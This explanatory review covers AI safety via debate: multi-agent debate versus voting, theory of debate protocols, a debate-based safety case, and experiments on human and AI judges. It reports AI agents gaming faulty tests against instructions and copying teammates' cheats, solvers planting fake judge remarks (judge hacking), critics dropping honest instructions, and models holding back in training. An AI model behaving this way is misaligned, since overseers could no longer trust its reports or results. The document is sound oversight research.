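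On the same set, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.4% with a vote of seven, 74.8% with ordinary debate and 87.2% with the selective system, which used about a fifth as much text as the vote. Five parallel runs of the selective system, followed by a vote, reached 88.0% and used about as much text as the ordinary vote. This is a small gain over the ordinary vote, eight more correct answers out of 500.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave each method the same limit of 960 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. A model could answer once, vote three times, or hold a debate between two agents with a moderator. These were the results, in percent:

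| Questions and model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Combining facts, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| School maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| School maths, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first only once, and then it used far more of its token allowance than the vote did. On school maths, debate may have done worse because it had to divide 960 tokens among seven short turns. Ministral's poor voting result on school maths is also questionable, as Hu and colleagues suspect that they set the randomness of its answers too high.

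The averages hide how many answers debate changed in each direction. In the case where debate won, it corrected 47 of the vote's mistakes but made 37 of its right answers wrong. When all three votes differed, debate corrected 16 answers and made only two wrong, so a rule that allowed debate only then would avoid most of the damage. But in the other 31 cases that debate corrected, at least two of the three votes had agreed on a wrong answer, so the votes alone gave little reason to call for a debate. (The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but its own breakdown gives 17.) The rule improved on the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, which could easily be chance.

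Nearly all these comparisons use small or superseded models, so they are weak evidence about how much debate would help today's strongest models. They do show that a debate has to beat a vote that uses a similar amount of compute before anyone can attribute any improvement to the arguing.

### Copying a teammate, even a rejected one

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up one another's errors and biases. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models debate whether answers were right or wrong, and no debate was more accurate than its best member working alone. A confident wrong verdict could lead an agent to abandon a correct one. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that when models debated the quality of answers, the first round increased their biases and later rounds did little to reduce them.

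Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

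Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them went on to cheat. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

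Vaid considers two explanations. The first is that an accepted cheat may act as permission, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied it. In a separate test, telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even with no example to copy. The second is that agents can learn how to cheat from the record, because it contains working code for a test that honest solutions cannot pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the code. In Dung's argumentation frameworks, by contrast, a defeated argument has no further effect on which conclusions stand.

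Warnings that explained the problem often worked better. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a team chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But 82% of agents still cheated after such a warning when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. A note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

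Cheating also spread when nobody marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such cheating begins in ordinary use. Vaid also didn't test the obvious remedy of deleting rejected cheats from the record so that other agents never see them.

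## Why might a debate let a weak judge check a stronger AI?

Multi-agent debate has no judge, and its agents are usually about equally capable. People who train advanced AI systems, by contrast, must score work they may be unable to check. Suppose a language model drafts a thousand-page contract. Reinforcement learning needs a score for the draft, but an expert would take weeks to go through every clause. If the expert skims it instead, training rewards the model for contracts that look right when skimmed.

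Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed getting help from a second AI as strong as the first. They compared this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move, but can ask another copy of the program for the best reply, then for the best reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score is easy to count.

### The rules and the bet

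A judged debate has these rules:

1. Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a "zero-sum" game), and reinforcement learning trains both of them to win.

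After training, people can ask a debater for its answer without holding a debate.

For example, suppose someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow one line of objections until they reach a statement the judge can assess, rather than listing all the advantages of each place. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Alaska was not the best answer. One short exchange can therefore represent a huge number of possible arguments, as long as both debaters always choose their strongest line.

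The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the hypothesis is true in a given setting.

### Checking one number out of 1,024

A council has paid 1,024 invoices, and Alice claims they add up to £500,100. The true total is £500,000. The judge has time to look at only one invoice.

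Alice must state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the two must add up to her total. If both were right, the total would be right too, so at least one is false. Suppose she gives the correct figure of £250,000 for the first 512 invoices and a false £250,100 for the rest. Bob points to the second half. Alice must now split it into two groups of 256, and again at least one subtotal must be false. After ten halvings, a single invoice is left. Alice says it is for £570, but the judge looks at it and sees £470.

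If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true subtotals throughout, and the last invoice would have matched her figure whichever halves Bob chose. The judge does ten additions and looks at one invoice. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one halving, so a million invoices would take 20.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes with at most 100 binary digits. There are about 10³⁰ numbers in that range, but halving the range 100 times leaves the judge with a single number to check for primality, which a computer can do quickly.

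### What a judge could settle in theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the question, n. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, it can grow like 2ⁿ. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle different classes of yes-or-no questions, depending on the help available:

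| Help for the judge | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| One adviser presents evidence | Some evidence convinces the judge | NP |
| Alice presents evidence and Bob replies once | Some evidence convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob take a polynomial number of turns | Alice can always answer Bob and win | PSPACE |

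NP includes satisfiability puzzles, because an adviser can show the judge a solution to check. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. An adviser can't normally prove this in one short message, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply. In a debate, Bob picks one reply and Alice has to answer only that one.

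Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any PSPACE question if both sides play optimally. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is false. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that always applies its rule correctly. Training would also have to find the optimal strategies. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

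The difference between debate and a single adviser is also smaller than it looks in the table. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a judge who can ask one all-powerful adviser a series of random questions can also settle every PSPACE question. However, this result requires a precise mathematical description of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that it fails when some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. Competing advisers avoid this difficulty.

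Sometimes one adviser is enough even then. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) want to avoid debate because it assumes that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, they prove that one adviser is enough when a conclusion would still hold if a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong, because the judge can then check a random sample. If 1% of the judgements are false, 300 random checks will find at least one false judgement 95% of the time. The method doesn't work for a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right, such as Alice's total.

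### The cost of honest play

In the debate about primes, Bob can't tell which half of Alice's count is false unless he can count the primes himself, which may take exponential time. A liar may have less work, since inventing a number is easy. If honest play takes too much computation, training will not produce it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. One debater writes out its whole argument step by step, the other points to one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

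The method also allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one for a flaw in its method. She predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that the study has this flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

The judge's workload can still be large even though it doesn't grow. When the published protocol accounts for human disagreement, the judge has to draw tens of millions of samples for the disputed step, even if the final answer is not very sensitive to errors in judgement. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that a practical number of samples would be enough.

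A bigger limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For a large program, she would have to explain every part of the code. This loses the main advantage of the halving method, which let the debaters examine a tiny part of an argument too long for anyone to write down.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a problem that came up when people tried out debates about physics. A dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated argument", which both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither knows where.

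Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell could keep narrowing the range and find a factor in about a thousand steps. RSA encryption is secure because finding such factors is hard.

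Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. But they found arguments about icebergs and a ball on a string that were much harder to tell from honest ones. To make one, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process. None of ten such claims looks especially doubtful, but if the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand.

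The judge can't reject every long argument just because the opponent says it must contain a mistake, since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument. An expert might sense from years of experience that an argument is suspicious but be unable to explain why to the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough power to verify. In their analogy, this reduces the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is like NP but lets the judge use random checks.

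### Letting the critic be unsure

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until a human can judge one directly. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward that grows with the size of the error.

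Suppose Alice's claim is false because exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that they can't all be true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If a human then judges it, nine times in ten it is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

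More generally, Bob can produce estimates that Alice can't reliably improve on, using not much more computing power than she does. But in the proof, the computing power required grows eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so Alice must divide her argument into only a few parts at a time.

However, Bob can give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He is then wrong by only ten points on each one, but completely wrong about the conclusion. The method therefore needs stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. The researchers measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

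An argument that fails if any of its ten subclaims is wrong has a ρ of 10. An argument that a drug works because two-thirds of all studies found that it does has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is (1/ρ)^(d + 1), where d is the number of times she can divide the argument. With d = 5, that is about 1/4,000 when ρ is 4 but 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10, and the smaller reward would make training far slower.

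Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up. If either condition fails, a true argument may lose, but a false one still shouldn't win on average, so the method becomes less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because one bad step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those parts of an argument with a proof checker such as Lean.

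This is progress on obfuscated arguments, but only for some kinds of argument. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that an error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem, and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read to decide a debate. Suppose a computation consists of s simple steps, each combining two earlier values. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's result and the two values that went into it, which take one bit each.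 The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

They also proved that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who read fewer could never reach some part of the question. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits to settle a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, and their own method can require more, such as about 63 bits if the computation takes n³ steps, where n is the question's length in bits. This is still very little to read, but the count doesn't measure how hard the bits are to understand. A judge can check one of the 1,024 invoices in a moment, while one disputed clause in a contract could take a lawyer all day. The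 result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody yet knows whether it holds when their computing power is limited.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge misreads 1% of the council's 1,024 invoices, or about ten, in ways Alice can predict. Alice adds her false £100 to one of these and tells the truth about all the others. Bob leads the judge to that invoice, the only one she lied about, but the judge misreads it and sides with her. Alice can therefore win every time with this lie, even though the judge is right about 99% of invoices.

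A judge's random mistakes are less serious than systematic ones, because looking again or asking other people can correct random mistakes but tends to repeat systematic ones. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people judge arguments by whether they agree with the conclusion, and that one debater's rebuttal might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They suggested training judges, giving more weight to better ones, identifying questions that people judge badly, and taking a majority vote of several judges.

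A vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each misread 1% of the invoices, independently. Alice now needs an invoice that at least three of them misread, and the chance that the list contains one is only about 1%. If all five misread the same invoices, she still has ten to choose from. Variety among the judges therefore matters more in a debate than in an ordinary poll, because a debater can search for a mistake that the judges share.

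Such a jury is hard to assemble from language models. *SLMJury* tested every panel of three from its five best judges, and the most accurate panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when all the models received the same prompt. People share biases too. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This study did not test full debates.

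Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, relies more on the design of the debate. He treats human judgement as a function that takes a question and returns possible answers with their probabilities. The debate procedure can only query this function, and it has to produce safe results even when some answers are systematically wrong. The researcher Wei Dai asked in reply how anyone would decide how much error to allow for. This is a serious problem because people would have to estimate the size of mistakes they don't know they are making.

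### A safety case built on debate

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the AI answers staff questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report, and is then reset.

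The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters that play this way give wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

These claims need several assumptions that the rules of debate can't guarantee:

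- The models do not hold back during training. A model might avoid trying a good counterargument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One test would be to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's rewards hardly fall, Bob probably wasn't holding back much that could have beaten her.
- Obfuscated arguments do not win. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate for this, so enough of the important questions must have stable arguments.
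- Human judgements are reliable enough on the questions that reach people. The sketch therefore leaves out questions about values.
- Training continues during use, because the AI will meet new kinds of questions and its behaviour may drift.
- The stakes are low, so that no small number of wrong answers can do great damage.

The last assumption matters because debate limits only how often the AI is wrong. With an error rate of 1%, 10,000 answers would include 100 wrong ones, and a misaligned AI could save its errors for the answers that mattered most. The offline data centre and the regular resets are meant to limit the harm from those errors.

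Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the wider approach. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers use them to work out how to reduce possible harms throughout a system's life, and the paper argues that safety cases for AI alignment rarely do this well enough.

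## Does debate work when it is tried?

Irving and colleagues said in 2018 that only experiments could show whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Since then, researchers have mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. A few have used the judge's verdicts as the reward in training, as the 2018 paper proposed.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. If judges do as well with consultancy as with debate, having an opponent didn't help them.

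Results up to 2024 were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained models to win debates about such texts, which raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains over consultancy when nothing was hidden from the judges, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), suggest that some of the early gains came from giving judges missing evidence, not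 from better checking.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge the whole problem and the whole proposed answer. Their debates had these steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer.
3. Both argue for their views over two rounds, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round.
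4. A weaker model judges whether the answer is right.

In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead of accuracy, which can be high even for a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, such a judge is 70% accurate. Macro-F1 is the average of one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Each score combines the share of those answers that the judge labels correctly with how often that label is correct when the judge uses it. The judge that approves everything scores 82 out of 100 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41.

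The table shows how much debate raised this score compared with consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
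| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge ended up about as good as the critic. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had nothing useful to add. Those judges also did less checking once a critic was present, and tended to summarise the disagreement rather than test the critic's objection.

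Debate helped mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer makes similar mistakes more likely.

There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so nobody can tell which condition matters more. The size of the gain is also uncertain. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

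Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges that saw only the opening positions did as well as judges that saw the whole debate, and in the successful pairings both kinds of judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper procedure for judging a finished answer, with one answer, one independent critique and one verdict.

### People improved more than AI judges

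*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

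The 507 human participants were divided among five conditions. In the ordinary debate condition, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debate group's gain may overstate the benefit, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. People who had guessed badly would tend to do better just by guessing again. Consultancy was also easy to beat. The consultant argued for the false answer in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half of the time.

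In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests they had learned something about the topic, but this was not clearly better than guessing.

Combining people's verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the individual answers and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident people's votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. Across the debate and discussion conditions, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

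Discussion after the debate did not make people's verdicts more accurate. Among those who took part in discussions, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after they talked. Discussion helped more with Wason's card puzzle, probably because its answer is easy to recognise, whereas nobody in these groups could look up American aviation policy.

Most of the AI judges had little to learn from the debate. The five commercial models were already right 85 to 93% of the time before it, probably because the facts were in their training data. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this might be chance, and it also got worse with consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

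Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a particular belief, which was true for half of them and false for the rest. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but made little difference to the other three commercial models. When Claude started with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. This is weak evidence that Claude judges arguments badly, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds for strong reasons. Some models may just have been following the first instruction.

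Panels of AI judges did little better. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy with three judges or with seven. Discussion made copies of Claude conform:

- When panels of three had to reach a consensus, members in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and members in the majority 5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.
- When they could disagree, a lone member with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer gave it up only 18% of the time.
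- Panels of seven drawn from different models gained six points from discussion, while panels of seven Claudes lost about three, a loss that could be chance.

The last result fits the argument that juries need members who make different mistakes. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mixture of models may not have caused the result.

### Can rhetoric win a debate?

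*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an argument can sway human judges. Two AI debaters argued about a short detective story that the judge had not read. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four strategies: anchoring judges on early information, arguing at greater length, adding jargon, or using logical fallacies. The side using the strategy was sometimes right about the culprit and sometimes wrong.

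In the study, 369 participants each judged one debate. On average, the strategies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual strategies ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each strategy to show that any one of them worked.

The average probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues used only altered debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. A bigger problem is that they rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out a new fallacy or explain that the jargon was empty. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to these strategies, but not how well a debater could counter them.

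Such a reply might help. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a strategy chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have been looking for faults in a side they had already rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so each figure comes from only two stories, and the gap may reflect one pair being easier rather than an advantage for the first speaker. Carro and colleagues found a bias towards the second speaker in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), so they had the debaters speak simultaneously in their 2026 study.

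### Training against an opponent

These experiments measured verdicts on debates between models that had not trained against the judge. Training gives a model many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors or biases.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent makes this harder. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They used competition-style maths problems with known answers, but hid those answers from the debaters and the judge. Each round of training worked like this:

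1. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
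5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues compared training the solver with a critic, training it without one, and rewarding it according to the true answers. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with the true answers. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers, (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), but added only 2.1 percentage points.

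The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks did not become common and accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

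Debate may have delayed judge hacking partly because the solver learned more slowly overall. Kenton and colleagues trained the debating model with a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of its practice was as the solver.

The critic was more useful when the judge was weaker. In another experiment, the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as good as with the normal judge and a single critique. But the arguments were poor, with critics inventing quotations from the solution and solvers answering in capital letters.

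Training with rewards also led the models to ignore instructions. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. This effect could also be useful, since a solver prompted to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead.

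### Why the critiques had to be short

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much credit to length. This ruins training because, if the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong answers get almost the same reward, and the solver is barely trained to produce right ones.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. All three kept the contest balanced enough to maintain the solver's accuracy, and the 74.7% figure pools these runs. At 150 words, the critic already used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. A drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters in some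 way.

Wells and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in a similar experiment. The solver's accuracy on maths problems rose, but critics learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct answers. In longer debates, some critics first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver could improve despite this because right answers may still receive more reward than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a right answer still receives six times as much reward on average. The solver's rising accuracy therefore does not show that the judge is safe from manipulation.

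Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells's experiment could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. The two experiments also used different judges and length limits. The critic spoke last in both Wells's experiment and the main version of Kenton's, so speaking last alone can't explain why critics took over in only one of them.

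### A cheaper imitation of training

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored them. The researchers then calculated how often the solution would be right if the solver submitted the best-scoring of two, five or twenty attempts. Choosing from more attempts simulates more training, because it selects more strongly for what the judge scores highly.

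On programming problems without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge preferred lowered the chance of getting a correct one. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques worked about as well as using ordinary ones, so nearly all the benefit came from having a critic at all. Arcadia Alignment warns that the test used only 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit from stronger critiques.

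One of the programming examples shows how a critic can persuade a judge with faulty reasoning. The task involves a random walk, and the simplest revealing case is a line of three points. A walker starts in the middle and moves at random until it has visited both ends. The first move reaches one end. From there, each pair of moves has a one-in-two chance of reaching the other end, so getting there takes four more moves on average. The correct answer is therefore an average of five moves.

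The proposed solution's formula gave six. One critique also calculated six and found no fault in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated four and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Gould and colleagues present this as a critic finding a counterexample. The formula does fail in this case, but four is also the wrong answer.

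### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what the judge could see, how far the debaters outclassed it, and whether anyone assigned the sides.

| Study | What the judge saw | Debaters' advantage | Were sides assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's, 2024 | The debate, but not the text | They had read the text | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | The whole problem and answer | Stronger models | No, the critic could agree |
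| Carro and colleagues | Two claims and the debate | Large over people, smaller over commercial models | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | The debate, but not the story | They had the story | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | The whole problem and solution | None at first, but it grew with training | The solver chose its answer, and the critic gained by opposing it |
| Wells's, 2026 | The whole problem and solution | Stronger model in the main test | As in Kenton's |
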